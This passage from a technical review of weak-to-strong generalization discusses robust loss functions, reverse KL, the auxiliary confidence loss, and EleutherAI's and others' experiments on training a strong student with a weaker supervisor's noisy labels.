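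If the error rate depends on the input, the factor becomes $1-2\eta(x)$. It is 0.8 where 10% of labels are wrong and 0.2 where 40% are wrong, so harder inputs count for less. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best student stays the same if this factor is positive everywhere and some student achieves zero loss on the true labels. If the lowest achievable loss is $\rho$, they bound the resulting student's loss by $\rho/(1-2\eta_{\max})$, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest error rate at any input. With $\rho = 0.05$ and a highest error rate of 40%, the bound is 0.25, five times the lowest achievable loss.

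Systematic errors violate the first of these requirements. Where every label is wrong, the factor is $-1$, and lowering the loss on the supervisor's labels raises the loss on the true labels. A supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same input therefore meets the requirement only if it makes no errors. A symmetric loss can still help when the student treats a group of inputs alike and most of their labels are right, but ordinary averaging also works in that case.

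Like MAE, other symmetric losses favour the wrong answer in regions where most labels are wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that any loss can be split into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label. For cross-entropy, the symmetric part is the unhinged loss, which is linear in the network's raw scores. MAE resists noise by weakening the influence of examples whose labels the model contradicts, whereas the unhinged loss lets examples the model already gets right keep a strong influence.

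### Generalized cross-entropy

Mean absolute error (MAE) is robust to wrong labels but hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu tested it with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. MAE's accuracy never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes.

The reason is the size of the gradient with respect to the labelled class's raw score, which the network converts into $p$. A small change in the score changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the gradient has size $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ for MAE. A new model with 100 classes gives each a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient starts at about 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under MAE. On a yes-or-no task, the model starts at $p=0.5$, where the gradients are 0.5 and 0.25, so MAE's disadvantage is much smaller.

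Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise is generalized cross-entropy:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

Here $q$ is a setting, not the label. At $q=1$ the loss is $1-p$, which is MAE. For small $q$, $p^q = e^{q\log p}$ is approximately $1+q\log p$, so the loss approaches $-\log p$, which is cross-entropy. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dL_q}{dp} = -p^{\,q-1} = p^q\left(-\frac{1}{p}\right),$$

which is cross-entropy's gradient multiplied by $p^q$. The table shows this weight for $q=0.7$, followed by the size of the gradient with respect to the raw score under each loss.

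| Student's probability for the label | Weight $p^{0.7}$ | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Some loss functions discount labels that the student gives a low probability. This is useful when the supervisor's label is wrong and a pretrained student can already answer correctly, because the student gives the wrong label a low probability and the label then has little effect on training.

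But the weight depends only on the probability the student gives the label, not on whether the label is right. Suppose the supervisor labels a hard question correctly and the student gives that answer a probability of 0.1. The student could learn from this label, but it gets a weight of only 0.20, the same as a wrong label with that probability. Or suppose the student has learned the supervisor's tendency to mislabel long prompts and gives those wrong labels a probability of 0.9. They get a weight of 0.93, nearly the full amount, so training reinforces the tendency.

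Zhang and Sabuncu's analysis assumes that errors do not depend on the input once the true class is known, and even then the guarantee is loose. With two classes, $q=0.7$ and 30% random flips, their bound allows the student's loss on true labels to exceed the minimum by 0.25, whereas a student that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.55. They also propose a truncated version, in which a label has no influence while the student assigns it a probability below a threshold such as 0.5. On a yes-or-no task, that removes every label the student currently contradicts, including the correct ones.

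### The early negative tests

Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy in their weak-to-strong experiments and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They also added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make the supervisor harder to imitate. The students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Burns and colleagues report both results briefly and without figures, call this group of experiments preliminary, and say that better tuning might change the outcome.

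Added noise fails against systematic errors because copying the supervisor still fits the labels better than answering correctly. Suppose the weak labels are 70% accurate. A student that answers everything correctly disagrees with 30% of them, while one that copies its supervisor exactly disagrees with none. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises these rates to 38% and 20%, which narrows the copying student's advantage from 30 points to 18.

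The null result for generalized cross-entropy has at least two possible explanations. The supervisor's errors may be systematic, in which case the loss offers little protection, or the students may not have copied enough errors for a robust loss to matter. The students imitated the supervisor poorly anyway, so Burns and colleagues suggest that methods to discourage imitation could matter more where students can fit the labels well. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit how closely a network fits its training data, also didn't improve results significantly.

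### Reversing the loss

Later researchers reversed the roles of the student and the supervisor in the loss. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and, from here on, let $p$ be the student's probability of "yes". Then

$$\text{CE} = -[\,w\log p+(1-w)\log(1-p)\,],$$
$$\text{reverse CE} = -[\,p\log w+(1-p)\log(1-w)\,].$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is closely related to cross-entropy. Forward KL is cross-entropy minus the entropy, or uncertainty, of the supervisor's prediction. That entropy is fixed during training, so forward KL and cross-entropy lead to the same student. Reverse KL is reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's prediction, which changes during training, so the two reverse losses are not equivalent.

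Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) base their argument for the reverse losses in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* on a known property of KL divergence. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks, while reverse KL concentrates it on one. They therefore expect a student trained with reverse KL to concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions and to be less affected by the small, unreliable probabilities the supervisor gives to other classes.

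This picture does not apply directly to yes-or-no questions, which have no second wrong class to ignore. If the student can answer each question separately, forward and reverse KL both have their minimum at $p=w$. They differ when the student must assign the same probability to several questions. Suppose the supervisor's probabilities of "yes" for four such questions are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01. Forward KL averages these probabilities, which gives 0.53, so the student answers "yes". Reverse KL averages the log-odds, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37, so the student answers "no". Reverse cross-entropy also favours "no" and pushes $p$ to 0.

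Under reverse KL, the supervisor's one confident prediction outweighs its three hesitant ones. This helps if the supervisor is more often right when it is confident. If the confident prediction is wrong, reverse KL spreads the mistake to the other three questions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and a weak model's biases.

Reverse cross-entropy is also closer to the older robust losses than its name suggests. Where the supervisor favours "yes", the formula can be rearranged as

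$$\text{reverse CE} = -\log w + \log\frac{w}{1-w}\,(1-p).$$

The first term does not depend on the student, and the second is MAE multiplied by the supervisor's log-odds. A label of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and a label of 0.6 a weight of 0.41. With hard labels, programmers in practice replace $\log 0$ with a finite number, so all the weights are equal. Lemire Paquin and colleagues and *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) both note that reverse cross-entropy is then a multiple of MAE. Generalized cross-entropy gives a label less weight when the student assigns it a low probability, and reverse cross-entropy does so both in that case and when the supervisor is less confident in the label.

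### Disagreement as a measure of the student's gain

Yao and colleagues support reverse KL with a guarantee that grew out of work on regression, in which models predict numbers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions. If the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the trained student still differs from it by 2, the student's error is at most 3.

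The proof is geometric. The functions the student could learn form a set, and the supervisor's function usually lies outside it. Training finds the function in the set closest to the supervisor's. If the set contains the true function and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean inequality, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

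In regression, the set of functions the student can learn is convex if only the last linear layer is fine-tuned on top of a frozen pretrained network. The theorem also requires the student to find the exact minimum over the whole data distribution, but Charikar and colleagues prove another version, with extra error terms, that allows for finite data and a slightly imperfect student. In their synthetic experiments, an eight-layer network learned from a two-layer one, and the gain matched the misfit almost exactly.

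The theorem applies to a student that fits its supervisor as closely as it can, so the misfit is the part of the supervisor's function that the student cannot represent. More disagreement does not necessarily make a student better, since a student that answers at random also disagrees with its supervisor often. In Li and Cai's terms, when the student can represent the true function, the misfit is $E_{\text{out}}$, and the student inherits all of $E_{\text{in}}$. A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly has no misfit and no gain. The theory therefore restates the problem of systematic errors but gives no way to remove them.

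### The guarantee for reverse KL

Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. If the student minimises reverse KL over a convex set that contains the true function, its KL error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the disagreement that remains between them. The same argument needs another assumption for forward KL, because a term that is linear in the reverse case becomes logarithmic. This does not show that forward KL performs worse.

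The convexity assumption is also more doubtful in classification than in regression. Yao and colleagues apply it to last-layer fine-tuning because linear functions form a convex set. But a classifier converts its linear scores into probabilities, and averaging the probabilities from two such classifiers generally gives a result that no single classifier of the same kind can produce. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this conversion typically violates the assumption.

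Yao and colleagues obtain a weaker bound for reverse cross-entropy, with an additional term of $\log k$. They consider this term negligible for yes-or-no tasks, where it is 0.69. But a student that answers 0.5 to every question also has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the bound guarantees very little.

Xu and colleagues remove the convexity assumption by averaging over the randomness of training. If researchers trained many supervisors on different samples, each would make some errors of its own and some that all of them share. The bias is the error of their average prediction, and the variance is the scatter of individual supervisors around that average. In the ideal case, the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it, which they call its posterior mean teacher. The gain then equals the expected misfit and comes from averaging out variance.

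Their worked example is a linear regression with a very large student. If the supervisor's weights have variance $B$ and the number of weak labels is a fraction $\gamma$ of the number of input dimensions, the gain approaches $B(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This agrees with Zeinalpour and Najafi's finding that additional labels can eliminate the student's advantage. But the example assumes that the part of the weights all supervisors share is negligible compared with the random part, so it doesn't cover shared errors.

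Shared errors seem to matter more in practice. Xu and colleagues measured bias and variance on Amazon product reviews, using GPT-2 and Qwen models, and found that bias was much larger. Combining several supervisors' predictions lowered the students' loss, mainly by reducing variance. Larger students also had lower losses, but mainly because their bias was lower. Pretraining probably explains this lower bias, since averaging supervisors cannot, but they acknowledge that existing theory lacks a quantitative account of pretraining's effect.

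### Experiments with reverse losses

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on two sets of Anthropic preference data, CAI-Harmless and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They trained each student for one pass over 4,000 weak labels and ran each experiment with three random seeds. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

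With Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the reverse losses performed better in only 7 of 12 settings. If each setting were a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur 39% of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors may put less noise on the non-target classes, leaving less for a reverse loss to correct. This explanation is hard to apply to yes-or-no tasks, where the target class's probability determines that of the only non-target class.

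Xu and colleagues give a different reason to use reverse cross-entropy, which is that it works better when the supervisor's labels have low confidence. They moved every label towards 0.5 without changing which answer it favoured. Accuracy fell quickly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy, even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5. If a label is 0.5004, ordinary cross-entropy stops raising the student's prediction once it reaches 0.5004, whereas reverse cross-entropy keeps raising it. The test is artificial, though, because rounding the labels to hard classes would also have undone the change.

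They then tested two ways of combining the reverse loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The first, from *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), is a weighted sum of the two losses ("symmetric" here does not refer to the symmetry condition). The second, confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, applies the reverse loss only to the 5% to 30% of labels the supervisor is least confident about. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy in per cent and how far each alternative differs from it in percentage points. The ranges cover the different supervisor-student pairs.

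| Dataset | Ordinary cross-entropy | Reverse alone | Weighted sum | Confidence-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless, 6 pairs | 93.05 to 96.48 | −1.10 to +0.67 | −0.35 to +0.75 | +0.05 to +0.90 |
| HH-RLHF, 6 pairs | 66.03 to 68.45 | +0.20 to +1.42 | +0.28 to +2.95 | +0.03 to +3.17 |
| Amazon Polarity, 3 pairs | 95.50 to 96.40 | 0.00 to +0.80 | +0.40 to +1.10 | +0.70 to +1.00 |
| ImageNet, 2 pairs | 61.70 and 66.68 | −17.03 and −12.05 | +0.02 and +1.74 | 0.00 and +3.35 |

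Reverse cross-entropy alone did worse than ordinary cross-entropy for five of the six pairs on CAI-Harmless, and far worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet result is expected given the link with MAE. With so many classes, the student initially gives the labelled class a tiny probability, which makes the gradient too small for the student to learn well.

The combinations did better, but their figures are the best of four settings for the confidence-adaptive loss and the best of five for the weighted sum. Picking the best of five equally good settings inflates a result by about 1.2 standard deviations if the results vary independently. With a standard deviation of half a point, that would produce an apparent gain of about 0.6 points, and many of the gains in the table are no larger. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the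 confidence loss of Burns and colleagues was picked from six settings and still finished below ordinary cross-entropy on five of the six CAI-Harmless pairs.

The largest gains on HH-RLHF, between 1.88 and 3.17 points, came from the combined losses with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. With ordinary cross-entropy and the same 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, this student scored 66.03%, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 68.45%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar reversal on Amazon reviews and suggest that an overly capable student may fit its supervisor too closely. Alternatively, the shared learning rate may have suited the larger student less well. In that case, the reverse losses may have corrected a training problem that had little to do with wrong labels.

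### Whether the early and later results conflict

The later results for reverse cross-entropy do not overturn the negative result for generalized cross-entropy. With hard labels, reverse cross-entropy is equivalent to generalized cross-entropy at $q=1$, so any advantage specific to the reverse loss must come from using the supervisor's confidence. Most of the larger gains also required mixing it with ordinary cross-entropy and choosing the best setting after seeing the results.

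Burns and colleagues also worked with much larger models and a wider range of tasks, and looked for improvements that were consistent across them. They could easily have missed or disregarded a gain of half a point on a few datasets. The later studies used students of at most 14 billion parameters in their language experiments and found their clearest gains on helpfulness preferences, where the supervisor's confidence may be more informative than usual. A direct comparison would train the same students with all of these losses and choose the settings without true labels. It would also measure how often each student repeats its supervisor's errors, because accuracy alone cannot show whether a student improved through less imitation or better optimisation.

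The evidence so far fits the view that robust losses mostly protect against random errors, which these students already resist. In the experiments with artificial errors, naive students trained with ordinary cross-entropy did not learn the random errors, so a robust loss could not help much. The symmetry condition gives no protection when a supervisor is consistently wrong. The null result for generalized cross-entropy is therefore consistent with the systematic-error explanation, but the result would be the same if naive fine-tuning had already recovered nearly everything that a change of loss could recover.

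## Training the student partly on its own predictions

A robust loss reduces the influence of labels that disagree with the student's predictions, but it does not replace them. If pretraining has already given the student more information about the task than its supervisor has, the student's predictions may be right where the weak labels are wrong. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues therefore trains the student partly on its own current predictions.

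### The auxiliary confidence loss

As before, let $w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $p$ the student's. Write $\text{CE}(q,p)$ for the cross-entropy of a student that predicts $p$ when the label is $q$. The student's hardened prediction $\hat p$ is 1 if $p$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(w,p) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat p,p).$$

The first term is ordinary training on the weak label. The second is lowest when the student is certain of the answer it already favours, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the two terms combine into one:

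$$L = \text{CE}\big((1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat p,\;p\big).$$

The student trains on a blend of the weak label and its own answer. Burns and colleagues call this a self-bootstrapping loss and relate it to the bootstrapping methods that Reed and colleagues (2014) and Arazo and colleagues (2019) developed for noisy labels. It also resembles self-training, in which a model labels its own training data.

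Suppose the weak label is 0.8, the student predicts 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. The hardened prediction is 0, so the blended label is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$. The blended label pulls the student up only to 0.4, so its answer stays "no", whereas ordinary cross-entropy would pull it up to 0.8 and change the answer to "yes". A student that started at 0.6 would get a blended label of 0.9, which is more confident than the supervisor's label.

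With $\alpha=0.5$, when the student answers "no", the blended label is $w/2$, which is below 0.5 unless the supervisor is completely certain. The weak label on a question therefore can't reverse the student's answer to it, although training on other questions still can, because it changes the same network. With $\alpha=0.3$, any weak label above 0.71 is enough to reverse a "no".

At the start of training, the student has not yet learned which task the labels describe, so its predictions are of little use. Burns and colleagues therefore start with $\alpha=0$ and raise it linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the final weight is 0.5, a weak label of 0.8 can overturn the student's answer only during the first 15% of training.

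### The threshold and the class-balance assumption

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student could lower the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each batch (the group of examples the model processes together) so that half of the predictions lie above it. If a batch has predictions of 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the hardened predictions are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

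This procedure assumes that both classes are equally common, which was true in these experiments because the researchers balanced the datasets. For other tasks, they recommend estimating the class frequencies from the supervisor's predictions. They consider the procedure practical only when there are few classes. It also adds a little noise, because a random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 examples of each class. As a result, the procedure would reverse about two of even a perfect student's answers per batch, usually those with the lowest confidence.

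The balance assumption adds information from outside the weak labels, and it can correct errors that depend on the class. For example, the earlier supervisor answers "yes" on 95% of the true "yes" examples and 55% of the true "no" examples, so a naive student answers "yes" to everything. A threshold at the median falls between the two groups, so the hardened prediction for the true "no" examples is "no". With $\alpha=0.5$, the blended labels for those examples average 0.275, and the student gets every example right. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would instead give an average of 0.775, and the student would keep answering "yes".

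Burns and colleagues found that balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets, but helped significantly in a few settings. Their supervisors had trained on balanced data, so probably few of them leaned strongly towards one class.

### Results with large students

The confidence loss raised the median PGR across 22 language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. On many datasets, that student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive fine-tuning. The loss also helped little or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models score worse even with true labels.

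Burns and colleagues kept their largest model out of development, so its result does not come from picking the best setting on the test data. The trend with size is harder to interpret because the largest students also had the higher value of $\alpha$, which may explain some of their advantage.

The loss also made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. On a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so this drop in agreement shows where the extra accuracy came from but is not separate evidence of how the loss works. In a few of the most successful settings, students agreed with their supervisors less often than they answered correctly, which can only happen if a student is right on more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

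The weak labels were the same with both losses, so naive fine-tuning had clearly not drawn out all of the largest students' knowledge. The most natural explanation for the difference is that naive fine-tuning led the students to imitate the supervisor's errors. However, the students may have been unusually well prepared for these tasks. On seven representative tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, which gives the model a few worked examples without training on them. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models often did about as well as after fine-tuning on true labels. Burns and colleagues also think many of the tasks had appeared in pretraining in some form. A student's own predictions would be less reliable on a task that was absent from pretraining.

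Burns and colleagues tried two simpler ways of rewarding confidence, which penalized predictions near 0.5 using either squared distance from 0.5 or entropy. Both helped when they trained only a linear classifier on the student's frozen features, but in full fine-tuning they were generally worse than the confidence loss. The researchers also had the student rephrase each input and rewarded it for answering both versions alike, but this brought no improvement on the datasets they tried. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, consistency between paraphrases corrects wrong labels, but the students may already have been consistent enough that rewarding it added nothing.

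Burns and colleagues also use "bootstrapping" for a chain of models in which each one labels fresh data for the next larger one. This is not self-training, because each model learns from a different model's predictions. On chess puzzles, a chain with two intermediate models raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Language tasks showed small gains, and reward modelling showed none.

Tests with smaller students have given mixed results. With GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, Yao and colleagues found a modest improvement from the confidence loss, and a larger one when they replaced its ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues found that the confidence loss mostly did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on the same dataset.

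### EleutherAI's experiments

In 2024, EleutherAI tested the confidence loss and several related methods, using a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. It trained each model for three passes over the data and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Its code processed one example at a time, so it used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold. The students outperformed their supervisor on all 21 datasets that had room for improvement.

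The confidence loss outperformed cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI calculated how likely a result this favourable would be if the loss made no difference on a typical dataset. A paired $t$-test, which compares averages, gave $p=0.135$, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave $p=0.079$. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit was weak.

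The count of 16 wins out of 21 looks more convincing on its own, since 21 coin tosses produce 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests give less favourable results because they also count the size of each difference, and the five losses tended to be larger than the sixteen gains. The confidence loss therefore seems to help on most datasets of this kind, but its average benefit is uncertain.

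A small effect is unsurprising for models of this size. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On these assumptions, its student corresponds to a model with about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute. The original experiments also showed little effect in that range. The choice of measure may matter too, because EleutherAI's AUC scores measure only ranking and would not show a gain from a better-placed cutoff between "yes" and "no".

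EleutherAI also tried two other losses. The entropy loss replaces the hardened prediction $\hat p$ with $p$ itself, which turns the second term into a penalty on uncertainty. The confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy, computed only on examples where the student's prediction is within a set distance of 0.5. EleutherAI set this distance to the median confidence of the weak labels.

The table shows what the student would end up predicting under each loss on a question with a weak label of 0.8 if training on other questions had no influence. It assumes that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and the window's limit is 0.3.

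| Loss | Student starts at 0.3 | Student starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence loss | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entropy loss | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence window | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The entropy penalty has no effect when the student's predicted probability is exactly 0.5 and very little effect nearby, so the weak label pulls the student past 0.5 to the supervisor's answer. The penalty then makes the student more confident in that answer than the supervisor was. The hardened prediction, by contrast, pulls the student back toward its own answer most strongly just before it crosses 0.5. The confidence window preserves answers the student was already sure of and trains it on the weak labels for the rest. In EleutherAI's experiments, none of the three alternatives was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

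In another experiment, EleutherAI used a trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. EleutherAI reasoned that even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it would do no worse than the first student, and that it might overfit less. Two rounds of relabelling brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI adds that after many rounds the copies might settle on whatever pattern is easiest for the model to learn, even if it is unrelated to the task.

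The remaining experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. EleutherAI took activations from the middle layer of the pretrained student and fitted two probes to the weak labels. One was a logistic regression, and the other gave each example the prevailing label among its 50 nearest neighbours. Such simple classifiers should follow patterns the student already represents more readily than the supervisor's particular mistakes. EleutherAI used them in three ways:

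- to answer the test questions directly
- to relabel the training data before fine-tuning the student
- to find and remove the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label

For the last purpose, it also tried TopoFilter, an existing method for noisy labels. TopoFilter connects examples that have similar activations and the same label, and keeps only the largest connected group for each label. It then removes examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels. On seven datasets, keeping only the largest groups removed more than 10% of the data.

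All the probe methods did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training. They sometimes did better on a single dataset, but did much worse on many others. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the strength of regularisation did not help noticeably. One likely reason is that a probe cannot extract everything a pretrained model knows. Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of their tasks, while fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%.

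EleutherAI suggests that naive training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows, which would explain why such different methods failed. This could be true even when the strong ceiling is above the student's score, because a model fine-tuned on true labels may learn something new from them. But it cannot be true of the largest students in the original experiments, whose median PGR rose by more than 0.50 with the same weak labels, and EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not apply to larger models. EleutherAI also used the confidence loss by default except when comparing losses, so the relabelling and probe experiments mostly measure what those methods add to the confidence loss, not to plain cross-entropy.

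### An adaptive weight for image models

A fixed $\alpha$ gives the student's prediction the same weight whether the student is nearly certain or almost undecided. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed a weight that changes with each image. Let $c$ be the student's probability for the class it favours and $s$ its probability for the class the supervisor favours. Their formula for the weight of the student's own prediction then simplifies to

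$$\beta = \frac{s}{s+c}.$$

$\beta$ is 0.5 when the two models favour the same class and smaller when they disagree. A student that assigns 0.55 to its own choice and 0.45 to the supervisor's gets a weight of 0.45, while one that assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1. The published formula therefore gives the least weight to the student when it most confidently contradicts the supervisor, although Guo and colleagues intended the weight to favour whichever model was more confident. In the earlier yes-or-no example with a weak label of 0.8, a student that starts below 0.5 would settle at 0.44, because $\beta$ rises towards 0.5 as the student's prediction approaches 0.5.

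Guo and colleagues gave many of their students true labels as well as the supervisor's predictions, which makes those results hard to compare with weak-to-strong training. But in five experiments on CIFAR-100, the students had only the supervisor's predictions. Students trained with the adaptive loss were 0.21 to 1.35 points more accurate than those trained with standard distillation, which teaches the student to match the supervisor's soft labels, and 0.19 to 0.42 points more accurate than those trained with the fixed-weight confidence loss. In the experiment with the largest gain, PGR was 0.48 for distillation, 0.56 for the fixed weight and 0.58 for the adaptive weight, so most of the improvement came from using the student's predictions rather than from adapting their weight.

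They also tested the losses on data with artificially wrong labels. Symmetric noise replaces labels with other classes at random, while asymmetric noise exchanges related classes, for example by labelling trucks as automobiles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and noise | Supervisor | Student alone | Distillation | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
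| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 92.98 | 93.69 | 93.54 | 92.60 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 95.80 | 96.13 | 95.90 | 95.10 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 73.20 | 74.80 | 75.49 | 74.99 | 75.61 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 76.16 | 78.20 | 77.61 | 78.34 | 78.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the fixed-weight loss made the student about one point worse than it was without a supervisor, and worse than the supervisor. The adaptive loss avoided this harm but brought no gain. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive loss added 0.81 and 0.44 points. The inserted errors depend at most on an image's class, not on the particular image, so these results are little evidence of how either loss copes with a weak supervisor's systematic errors.

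The adaptive loss is safer to use, though, when there are no true labels for choosing settings, because its accuracy is less sensitive to them. When Guo and colleagues varied the settings, accuracy changed less with the adaptive loss's temperature, which controls how sharp the predicted probabilities are, than with $\alpha$ in the fixed-weight loss.

### Retraining on the student's own labels

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, repeated the relabelling experiment with Qwen1.5 students of 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each student on eight tasks together, including arithmetic, planning and science questions, using labels from the next smaller model. A second student trained on the first student's answers was less accurate than the first. Combining weak labels with student answers worked better than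 using student answers alone, but no better than using weak labels alone.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence and a lack of diversity. They argue that a model trained on its own answers becomes more confident in those answers, whereas a different model's labels expose it to a wider range of answers. As evidence of overconfidence, they cite questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the student got wrong. These errors show that the student failed to learn from some correct labels, but not that it was overconfident on those questions.

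Another possible explanation is that relabelling can leave fewer errors but make those that remain more systematic. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the training questions and the student on 78%. The student might correct the supervisor's errors on 14% of the questions and introduce its own on another 6%. Relabelling then raises the accuracy of the labels by 8 points, but it discards the correct labels for that 6%, which were the only evidence that the student was wrong there. The remaining errors are also easier to learn, because an identical copy of the student can represent the student's mistakes, while a larger model may be unable to reproduce a small supervisor's mistakes in detail.

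### When the student's predictions help

When student and supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Giving weight to the student's answer improves the labels if the student is right in more than half of these cases, that is, if it is more accurate than its supervisor overall. Whether the confidence loss helps depends on the student's accuracy early in training, when its predictions begin to outweigh the labels. A large pretrained model may need only a few labels to recognise a familiar task and will then be right in most disagreements. A small model may still be making many errors of its own at that point, and the loss makes the labels less likely to correct them. This would explain why the loss slightly harms small students.

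The same condition seems to apply to newer methods that rely on the student's existing knowledge. One method that AI agents found for Wen and colleagues in 2026 relied heavily on the student's predictions before fine-tuning. It carried over from chat preferences to checking mathematical answers but failed on checking code, where those predictions were much weaker. The researchers did not include the confidence loss among the four earlier methods they tuned for comparison.

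A more serious problem arises when the student has already learned the supervisor's error. If a wrong weak label is 0.8 and the student agrees with it, the blended label is 0.9, and training makes the student more confident in the mistake. The confidence loss can therefore correct only errors that the student has not learned by the time its own predictions gain weight. It protects less against errors that are easier to learn, which is consistent with its small effect when the supervisor's answer appeared in the prompt.

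Accuracy alone can hide this kind of failure. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) therefore also examines the student's confidence, since a student may become confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots. Such a student looks the same as one that has learned to ignore bad labels, because both are confident in their answers. Researchers could tell them apart with a small set of clean labels. With the true answers to 50 randomly chosen disagreements between student and supervisor, they could estimate how often the student is right when the two disagree, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. They could then detect a student that is right, or wrong, in three-quarters of its disagreements before deciding how much weight to give its predictions.

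## Early stopping, small-loss selection and co-teaching

Like the confidence loss, several older methods for noisy labels depend on timing. They assume that a network fits most of the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones, so it is most accurate partway through training. Early stopping ends training at that point. Small-loss selection continues training but drops the labels on which the network's loss is high. In co-teaching, two networks make this selection for each other.

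### Why correct labels should come first

Suppose that 100 similar questions have the same true answer and the supervisor has mislabelled 30 of them at random. Early in training, the 70 correct labels outweigh the 30 wrong ones, so the network soon answers all 100 questions correctly. It can fit the wrong labels only by learning details that distinguish each of those 30 questions from the others, which takes much longer. Until then, the correct labels have low loss and the wrong ones have high loss.

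*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) bases its method on earlier experiments in which deep networks learned easy patterns in the first few passes through the data and eventually memorised the wrong labels too, whatever the architecture or training algorithm.

### How co-teaching works

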